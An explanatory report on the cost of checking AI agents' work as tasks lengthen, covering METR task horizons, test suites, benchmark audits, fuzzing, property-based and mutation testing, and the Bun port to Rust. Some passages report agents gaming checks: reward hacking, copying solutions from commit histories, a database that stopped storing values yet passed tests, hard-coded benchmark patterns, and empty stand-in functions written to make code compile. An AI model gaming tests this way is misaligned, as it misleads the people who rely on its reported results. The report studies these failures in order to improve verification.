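# Whether Automated Checking Can Keep Verification Cost Flat as AI Tasks Get Longer

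## What would it mean for checking costs to stay flat as AI tasks get longer?

AI systems that write software now work largely as agents. A person describes a task, and the system plans the work, writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues until it has a result to return. In March 2025, the best of these systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour. By late 2026, they succeeded as often on some tasks that take one more than a day.

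Someone still has to check whether the result is right. The verification cost is the human time, machine time and money needed to reach a stated level of confidence in a piece of work. A long task usually leaves more to check than a short one, so this cost could easily grow as tasks get longer.

Engineers have long given part of this job to machines. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A static analyzer looks for faults in code without running it. Formal verification gives a machine-checkable proof that code does what it should on every input the proof covers. More recently, developers have begun to use AI reviewers, which are language models that judge work usually written by a language model. “Checker” here means any of these. If checkers can do most of the checking, people can delegate longer tasks without spending more of their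 own time on it. Otherwise, human checking limits how much AI work anyone can safely use.

### How METR measures task length

Most figures on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

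*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

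*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth used to be slower. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023.

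The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks, because few people have done them. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that METR's horizon estimate of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI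 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

METR's choice of tasks matters more for checking than any of this, because the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. The 27-hour figure therefore describes work for which somebody has already solved much of the checking problem. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

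METR still needs people to run its evaluations, even with automatic scoring. About a thousand runs could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Some of the delay comes from broken infrastructure and some from reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what the checker's designers wanted to measure. Software flags suspicious runs, and then several human reviewers go through them.

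### Shorter horizons on real work

AI companies have begun to publish figures for the tasks their own staff delegate, and these horizons are much shorter. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents succeed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the same months, so some of the gain may come from staff getting better at choosing what to delegate.

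The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for matching models on METR's scale. The METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports internal horizons of an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

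These ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the METR-style estimates from a general benchmark score, and because staff may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete as described. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no system could reach 80% at any length. Still, it is clear enough that models do worse on real work than the METR-style estimates suggest. Real work depends on context that benchmark tasks leave out, and part of it calls for judgment, on which METR also finds models weaker. A manager who reads “27 hours” and hands over a 27-hour task from the company's own work should expect it to fail much more than half the time.

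### When making gets cheaper faster than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem using two costs. The cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify it falls slowly, if at all, because verification depends on human time and experience. The difference between the two creates a "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. This gap determines the "verifiable share", the part of AI output that people can afford to verify.

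Sorting tasks by the two costs gives four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early AI products were in the safe industrial zone, since a person can judge a chat reply or a few lines of code in seconds. Catalini and colleagues argue that longer tasks move work into the runaway risk zone, where a firm gains by deploying unchecked work and others bear much of the risk. They also expect the supply of capable human checkers to shrink, because people learn to verify by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

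The argument depends heavily on the premise that people do the verifying. If machines could verify reliably, the cost of verification would also fall with the price of computing, and the gap need not widen. Catalini and colleagues want verification to grow along with AI's abilities, but they distrust the obvious shortcut of having AI check AI. They expect the two to share blind spots, which would create false confidence in faulty work that a checker had passed. Experiments on particular checkers can settle how far that fear holds, which a model of the whole economy can't.

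### What goes into the cost

The model treats verification as a single cost. In practice it has four parts, and they don't all grow in the same way.

Before any checking, someone has to write a specification, a statement of what the work must do that is precise enough to check against. This is easy for a sorting routine, whose output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. For a billing system it may take weeks, and much of the effort goes into deciding what the customer wants. Tests also need an oracle, which is a source for the correct result. If an engineer writes down that the input 3, 1, 2 should produce 1, 2, 3, that note is the oracle for one test.

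The main cost of running the checker is machine time, which is often cheap, though AI reviewers use the same expensive models as AI writers. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI valued its median agent use in October 2026 at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. A reviewer that read all of the output would add to that cost.

Then someone has to sort the reports. Some will be false alarms, which flag correct work as faulty, and ruling out a fault can take a while. If a checker raises one false alarm for every hour of delegated work, and each takes ten minutes to dismiss, then sorting the reports from a 27-hour task takes four and a half hours even if the agent made no mistakes.

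The last part of the cost is the damage from faults that get through. A checker's catch rate is the share of real faults it reports, and its miss rate is the share it doesn't. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Those misses did fairly little damage. A fault in a payment system or a medical device could cost far more than all the checking that came before it.

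### Three meanings of “flat”

When people say that checking costs should stay flat, they may have any of three things in mind.

Under the most ambitious definition, checking costs stay flat if a person spends the same time checking each task, however long the task is. For example, they would spend six minutes checking a task whether it takes one hour or 27. If tasks get ten times longer each year, the minutes of human checking per hour of delegated work must fall by a factor of ten each year.

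A weaker meaning is that checking time stays flat per hour of delegated work. At six minutes per hour, the 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours to check. Delegation still saves a lot of time, but there is a limit to how much work one person can check. OpenAI's researchers averaged about 46 hours of agent runtime per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). At six minutes per hour, checking would fill more than half of a researcher's workday. Agents usually work faster than people, so that runtime may well contain more than 46 hours of human-equivalent work.

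The third meaning is flat cost at a fixed risk of undetected error. It matters because anyone can meet either of the first two standards by checking less carefully. A company that accepts one faulty result in a hundred tasks has to keep to that figure as the tasks get longer. That gets harder with length because, when tasks become ten times as long, the same accepted risk per task allows only a tenth of the risk per hour of work.

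### How good does a checker have to be?

A small model shows what fixed risk demands of a checker. It starts from an idea that the philosopher Toby Ord put forward in 2025: an AI agent's success on long tasks may have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Suppose that fatal errors, the kind that ruin the result, arrive at a constant rate as the work goes on. Let H be the task horizon and L the length of the task. Every stretch of length H halves the chance that the work is still sound, so the chance of success is

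2^(−L/H).

At L = H this gives 50%, which is just the definition of the horizon. It also shows how little a 50% horizon promises to someone who needs reliability. If H is 27 hours, the model predicts 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.)

Now add a checker that catches a share r of the fatal errors, and suppose that the agent repairs every error it catches. Errors that survive arrive at only (1 − r) times the old rate, and the chance of success becomes

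2^(−(1−r)L/H).

| Share of fatal errors caught and repaired (r) | Success at L = H | Success at L = 2H | Success at L = 10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no checker) | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.986 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

Task length matters only relative to the horizon. If AI systems improve so that H grows tenfold, and people delegate tasks ten times as long, L/H stays the same, and a checker with the same catch rate gives the same reliability as before. Checkers need to improve to maintain reliability only if tasks grow faster than the horizon. But the relevant horizon is the one for the work being delegated. If H is 27 hours on a benchmark but three hours on a company's own projects, a 27-hour project there has L = 9H, and a checker with r = 0.9 raises the success rate to only 54%.

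At L = H, a checker that catches nine errors in ten still leaves about one task in fifteen faulty. For 99% of tasks to be free of errors, the catch rate must be about 0.986, so the checker may miss only one or two errors in a hundred. At L = 10H, it would have to miss fewer than two in a thousand to reach the same 99%.

All of this depends on three assumptions, and none of them is quite true. The constant error rate is the easiest to test. If OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks, a constant rate implies about 8% success at three hours, but OpenAI reports 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Success evidently falls much more slowly than a constant rate implies, probably because tasks of the same length differ a great deal. METR found that GPT-5, an older model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third.

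That finding also weakens the assumption that the agent repairs every error the checker catches. An agent that can do the task will probably fix a slip once the checker points it out. But an agent that fails the task every time may just fail again, and then a person has to step in. The checker has still kept people from trusting faulty work, but it hasn't saved them time.

The third assumption is that misses are independent, so each error has the same chance of being caught whether or not the others were. This matters most when stacking checkers to reach 0.986. Two independent checkers that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, but if both miss the same errors, the combined catch rate stays at 90%. Such correlated misses are a particular worry when the writer and the checkers are all language models.

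## How much does passing a test suite prove about AI-written code?

Coding agents run test suites as they work, and most coding benchmarks use these suites to decide whether an agent has succeeded. A suite often contains thousands of tests, and a program passes only if it gives the expected output on every one.

Passing a test suite shows that a program is correct on the inputs in the suite. Occasionally, the suite covers every possible input. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all, and passing proves that the circuit adds correctly. A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, far too many to test.

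For nearly all real programs, a test suite checks only a sample of the possible inputs. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a suite of 1,000 tests drawn at random from users' inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. More generally, if a program passes n such tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of its inputs, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests.

This only works if the test inputs resemble real use and nobody has fitted the program to the tests. Coding agents make the second condition hard to meet because they typically run the tests and revise the code repeatedly until everything passes. Human programmers do this too, but an agent can do it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

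### The oracle problem

Running a test usually takes a fraction of a second, but deciding what the output should be can take much longer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Suppose a shop asks an agent for code that calculates shipping charges, with free shipping on orders over $50. Tests for a $60 order and a $20 order are easy to write. It's harder to write one for a customer who places a $55 order and then returns a $10 item. Running the code shows what it does in that case, but whether the result is right depends on the shop's policy, and someone has to decide what that is.

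Tests written by the same agent that wrote the code help catch slips, such as a misplaced minus sign, but not a misunderstanding of the request. The code and the expected outputs will contain the same misunderstanding, so the tests will pass.

Line coverage, the usual measure of how thorough a test suite is, is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. It doesn't measure whether the tests check the results. Running the shipping code on a $60 order and a $20 order might well execute every line, giving 100% coverage. But if the tests check only that the program didn't crash, they would pass even if the shop charged $1,000 for delivery. Low coverage is still informative, because it reveals code that no test has run.

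### What happens when researchers add tests

One way to measure what a test suite misses is to run more tests on programs that passed it. The EvalPlus project did this in 2023 with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. The project added about 80 times as many tests, and many programs that had passed the original ones failed. These programs were small functions with fairly clear descriptions, so tests should work well on them.

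Later work has mostly used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent gets the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs some tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and some that passed before, which should still pass.

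Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined patches that the benchmark had accepted. According to Krentsel and colleagues, 7.8% of these patches failed the developers' own tests. The benchmark can miss such failures because it runs only the test files that accompanied the original fix, not the project's full suite.

Turning that into a catch rate also requires knowing how many patches the benchmark rejected. Suppose it accepts 600 patches out of 1,000. About 47 of the 600 are faulty, and if all 400 rejected patches are faulty too, the tests caught 400 of 447, or 89%. The true figure would be lower, because the full suite also misses some faults. At a task length equal to the horizon, 99% reliability requires a catch rate of about 98.6%.

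A company that runs its whole suite on every change would avoid this kind of miss. The effect of task length on the miss rate is harder to know. Experienced engineers judged that about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take less than an hour, and the original fixes for those tasks averaged between five and fourteen changed lines, which leaves few places for a fault to go untested.

### When the tests are wrong

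Tests can also fail correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

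The audit started with an automated filter, which read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

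OpenAI found four main kinds of fault. Some tests are too strict and require implementation details that the task description never mentions. Some descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and others point towards the wrong behavior. These three faults can make correct work fail, which in everyday use would mean false alarms. The fourth fault, tests too loose to detect an incomplete fix, creates false confidence. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in only 4.1%.

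The true figure may be higher than 9.4%, because the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts, so it could have missed tests that were too loose to produce many failures.

The best score also looks too high. If the engineers were right, about 180 tasks had faults that tend to make correct solutions fail. A model that solved all the remaining tasks but none of these would score about 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least 36 of the 180. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a model can often infer a project's habits from nearby code. Others may be copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from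 the projects' commit histories.

Much of the trouble comes from using tests for a purpose their writers didn't intend. A developer who writes a test alongside a fix wants to confirm that particular fix, often after discussing it at length with colleagues, so the test doesn't need to accept other correct solutions. But a test used to judge an agent that sees only the bug report must accept any correct solution. Finding out which tests to trust takes a lot of human work. Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks requires 1,430 reviews.

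### Porting Bun

The oracle problem mostly goes away when a correct program already exists, because running the old program on an input shows what the new one should do with it.

The largest well-documented example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, and a steady supply of crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, has a compiler that rejects many of the mistakes behind them. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, tells it, a rewrite by hand would have taken a small team a full year. With Anthropic's model Claude it took 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

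The old program already defined what Bun should do. Its source code served as a very detailed specification, because Sumner wanted a mechanical, file-by-file translation with as few changes in behavior as possible. Its test suite served as the oracle, with about a million assertions that each compare a result with the expected one. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against the Rust version.

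Before any translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and read through the resulting guide. Claude then translated three files as a trial, followed by all 1,448. Two AI reviewers checked each piece of work, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. Once all the code was translated, none of it worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. After Claude fixed those, 972 test files failed in the first full run of the test suite. Two days later the number was down to 23, and on May 14 the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

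Sumner didn't read the million or so lines of new code. Most of the human effort went into watching the agents' output for problems and changing their instructions. For example, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. A few hours later the problem had stopped.

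By a rough estimate, Sumner spent less than two minutes on the port for every hour of work he delegated. The manual rewrite would have taken about 6,000 hours if the small team had three people, while the 11-day port took Sumner 176 hours even if he worked 16 hours a day. This estimate leaves out the later checking and the years that Bun's developers had spent on the tests.

The suite was far from complete, though. Sumner lists 13 bugs that the team fixed in Bun's last Zig release, nearly all of them memory errors or leaks. These bugs had got past the same suite, a memory-error detector that the team ran on every change, and continuous testing with random programs. A translation that passes the suite could contain similar faults. Rust's compiler rules out many of them, but not in code marked "unsafe", which a mechanical port from Zig needs. An AI reviewer caught one case where the new code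 compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

Wide use is another check on the code. On July 19 the programmer Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found an unreleased version of Bun along with the names of 563 Rust source files. The port was apparently already running on millions of devices with few complaints. This is good evidence that the port works for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but much weaker evidence for the rest.

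### The database that stopped storing data

Speeding up a program seems similar to porting one, because its behavior should stay the same and the old version can serve as the oracle. But this can go badly wrong, as one case shows.

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, studied AI agents that build such stores to order. One agent, assigned to make a store faster, produced a version that handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values with a fixed formula from a starting number, so the store could keep that number and recalculate each value on demand.

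Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, trace this to two separate omissions. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values users give it, a requirement the team admits had not occurred to them. The tests also used predictable values, unlike those in real use.

The tests in Liu and colleagues' main evaluation suggest why people overlook such things. A store had to pass five tests before its speed counted, covering crashes and reads that return a mixture of old and new data. Database engineers worry about these because they are mistakes engineers make, but no engineer would submit a store that doesn't save data.

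The missing test, which saves random values and reads them back, takes minutes to write once someone has thought of it. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recommends keeping some test cases hidden from the agent. That is sensible, but it would have helped here only if the hidden cases used unpredictable values, because even a thousand more cases from the same formula would have passed.

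A less extreme case is GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Its developers reported speeds 22 to 61 times those of two leading engines. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) found that ordinary query processing couldn't explain this, because Umbra, one of the two engines, ran the benchmark in about 540 milliseconds, and moving the data through memory alone takes about 280. Most of the gain came from preparing special data structures for each query in advance. In a mode without that preparation, the agents had hard-coded the benchmark's row-numbering pattern. The code checks that the data fit this pattern, so the answers can still be right, but the speed depends partly on features specific to the benchmark.

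### When testing costs stay flat

Ports are the best case for testing because the goal is only to match the old program, which can supply the right answer for any input, however long the port takes. People still have to choose the inputs or find a way to generate them. As Krentsel and colleagues point out, if no test stores a four-megabyte value, nobody knows whether the new version can store one. Any mistakes in the old program also count as correct answers.

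Optimization tasks have the same oracle but are riskier because the agent has a score to raise. The agent can gain speed by sacrificing anything that users need but the tests don't check. Human checking can stay roughly flat here too, provided the suite compares the old and new versions on fresh, realistic inputs and someone investigates gains that seem too good.

New behavior is different because there is no old program to compare it with. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an agent system a $50 budget to build a key-value store for their hardware. The store was fast but lost updates. The plain-English description was vague about how several operations should behave together, and the agent exploited that vagueness in its design. In another experiment, people reading the code found that a fast store had a data race, a fault in which the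 result can depend on which of two concurrent operations happens first.

Testing is weak against data races because the number of cases grows so quickly. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of twenty steps each in about 138 billion. Work like this also takes significant machine time. Zheng and colleagues needed about four hours to measure the speed of one candidate store, so one machine could measure about 42 a week.

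The human time needed for verification grows more slowly, but it does grow. Suppose each hour of work on a new product raises three questions like the one about the returned item, and a person needs five minutes to settle each. A 27-hour task then needs nearly seven hours of someone's time before the tests can have the right expected outputs. Faster machines don't reduce that time. An agent can answer the questions itself, often sensibly, but then the tests check the code against the agent's guesses about what people want.

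## Can fuzzing, property-based testing and mutation testing supply the missing tests?

Test suites miss faults mainly because nobody tried the input that triggers the fault or nobody specified the correct result for it. Three methods older than language models can help. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Property-based testing also generates inputs, but it checks each result against a general rule. Mutation testing introduces small faults into a program to check whether the existing tests detect them.

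Fuzzing, property-based testing and mutation testing used to take a lot of skilled work to set up. Language models can now do much of that work, so an agent could in principle supply the missing tests itself.

### How the methods work

Suppose an agent writes a quicksort function to sort a list of numbers. The function takes the first number as a "pivot", puts the smaller numbers to its left and the larger numbers to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. It wrongly drops any other copy of the pivot, which is neither smaller nor larger, so the list 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. The correct version puts numbers larger than or equal to the pivot on the right.

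A fuzzer would run this function on a stream of generated lists. Most modern fuzzers start from a few sample inputs and change them at random. If a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. This makes the search much faster. Suppose a program fails only when its input starts with four particular bytes. A random input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of starting that way. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so a fuzzer that tries every value for each byte in turn needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

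A fuzzer detects bugs by looking for crashes, so nobody has to work out expected outputs. Developers usually add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. A fuzzer might find that some very long lists make the sorting function call itself too many times and crash. It would never report the missing 3, because losing a number doesn't cause a crash.

A property-based test needs a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a generator, which is code that produces such inputs. The Python library Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If one breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that still breaks it, to give people a short counterexample.

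The obvious rule for sorting is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends property-based testing for AI-written code, uses only this rule in its sorting example. But the faulty function satisfies this rule on every input, as would a function that always returned an empty list. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test must also check that the output is a rearrangement of the input. With that rule added, Hypothesis should soon find an input that fails and reduce it to a list like 0, 0.

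Mutation testing can show that the first rule was too weak. A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Suppose the agent had written the correct function but tested only the order of the output. One standard mutation replaces "larger than or equal to" with "larger than", which recreates the mistake above. The test still passes on this mutant, so the developer learns that nothing checks for lost numbers.

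Someone has to review the mutants that survive the tests, because some are harmless. Quicksort normally stops dividing a list when fewer than two numbers are left. A mutant that stops only when the list is empty does a needless step but still returns the right answer, so no test of the output could catch it.

### Can language models write good properties?

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran the tests and reported the failures it classified as real bugs. It produced 984 reports from 933 modules. The researchers checked 50 of these, drawn from the 80% that the model had scored highest, and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs and 16 (32%) to be worth reporting to the maintainers. For example, a function in the numerical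 library NumPy sometimes drew negative random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values.

The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per real bug, but this excludes the work of sorting the reports. At ten minutes each, 984 reports would take 164 hours to sort, more than the 137 hours the agent ran. Sorting is also hard, and the two researchers often disagreed at first about which bugs were real. In one report, the agent flagged a date library's Easter function for returning dates that weren't Sundays, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars.

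Ranking the reports helps filter out false alarms. Of the 21 reports that got full marks under a later scoring scheme, 18 were real bugs. But if the sample of 50 was typical, anyone who read only those 21 would have missed several hundred other real bugs.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten widely used programs, including compilers and databases. They examined 30 of its test failures and found that only nine were real bugs. For a larger bug hunt, they used a language model to discard likely false alarms, then read each remaining candidate before reporting it. They filed 180 reports, of which maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected three. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

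Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 were about wrong results, which an ordinary fuzzer would miss. One of these was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. When set to run a job every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, it also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

Fuzzers still have the advantage in finding crashes. The fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes in two compilers, while the agent's tests found four, none of which were among the 23. But the agent tested only 30 features of each compiler, and MetaMut could exercise the whole compiler.

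These results may be better than an agent would get on new software. Documentation supplied 78% of the properties, and established programs have a lot of it. An agent building something new may have only a few paragraphs of instructions, so it would have to take more of its properties from the code. Those properties can reveal inconsistencies in the code but not behavior that is consistently wrong.

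### AI-written fuzzing harnesses

A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but a program uses a software library by calling particular functions in a particular order. A harness is a small program that turns the bytes into those calls. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, uses harnesses to fuzz more than 1,000 open-source projects continuously. Google (2024) announced that harnesses that AI had written or improved found 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on.

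A bad harness can crash a correct library. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes from AI-written harnesses. In many of the false crashes, the harness called an internal function before the library was ready. The crash reports look the same either way, so someone has to trace each one to its cause.

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, automated much of this work. Before fuzzing starts, their agent tests its own harness with inputs designed to expose mistakes in it. These checks caught 44 crashes caused by new harnesses. The researchers then sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects, whose maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two.

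A faulty harness can also create false confidence by preventing the fuzzer from reaching real bugs. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 harnesses already in use on OSS-Fuzz and found 53 problems, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Repairing the harnesses exposed a memory fault in OpenSSL that had been there for over 25 years.

Maintainers have limited patience for AI-written harnesses and bug reports. When Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 projects about them, 58% never replied. Maintainers who did reply worried mainly about false alarms, which earlier automated tools had sent them in large numbers.

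### Mutation scores of AI-written tests

Mutation testing has shown that test suites with high coverage can still miss most faults. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found test suites with 100% coverage that detected only 4% of planted faults, or mutants. They also built a tool that shows a model the undetected mutants and asks it for tests to catch them. The resulting tests detected a larger share of the mutants than tests from ordinary prompting did.

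*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined what AI-written tests miss. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions, and about a fifth of the tests failed to run successfully. The rest concentrated on ordinary inputs. When a function could receive a negative number, the tests tried one only 24% of the time. The figure was 35% for null (a missing value) and 39% for empty inputs such as blank text. Shi and colleagues also planted faults in error-handling code, where the tests scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

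Asking for more tests doesn't reliably help. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied 101,123 AI-written tests for Java methods with known bugs in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), and found that the number of tests had little to do with the mutation score. Mutation scores were useful for comparing models when the code was already correct and the tests were meant to catch future mistakes.

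They are much less useful when the code may already be wrong, which is the usual situation with new AI-written code. Mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the original program, so it leaves out any test that has exposed a real bug. In the sorting example, it would have to exclude the test for lost numbers, which fails on the faulty function. The remaining tests could get a high mutation score just by checking that the function keeps behaving as it does now, faults included.

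### When the same model writes the code and the tests

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) uses the term "common-mode failure" for a misunderstanding that an agent's code and tests share. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote solutions to short Python tasks, and the researchers kept the faulty ones. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from a new conversation detected 25%. Showing a model the code reduced detection even when the model also had the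 task description, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Line coverage was around 97% with or without the code, so it didn't reveal the difference in fault detection.

Real bugs show a similar pattern. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 11 models either the faulty or the corrected version of 318 Java methods. Of the tests written from the corrected version, 8.5% could expose the bug, compared with 3.0% of those written from the faulty version. Some tests required the faulty behavior, and reasoning models wrote more of these than other models did. When the models first described what the method was supposed to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code, the average number of methods whose bugs the tests exposed rose from 45 to 73 out of 318.

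Separating the tests from the code is therefore worth doing, but it leaves the catch rate far below the 98.6% needed for 99% reliability at the task horizon. In the half-life model, catching and repairing 14% of fatal errors raises the success rate at that horizon from 50% to 55%, and catching 25% raises it to 59%. Typical catch rates may be higher, because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect and mostly used small models.

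Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including one running Claude Opus 5.5, series of 20 requests from real Python projects and checked the results with hidden tests. The agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a fault.

### How the costs grow

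Fuzzing gets less productive the longer it runs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of the projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The figure fell below 5% by the 26th session, and the median after that was about 2%.

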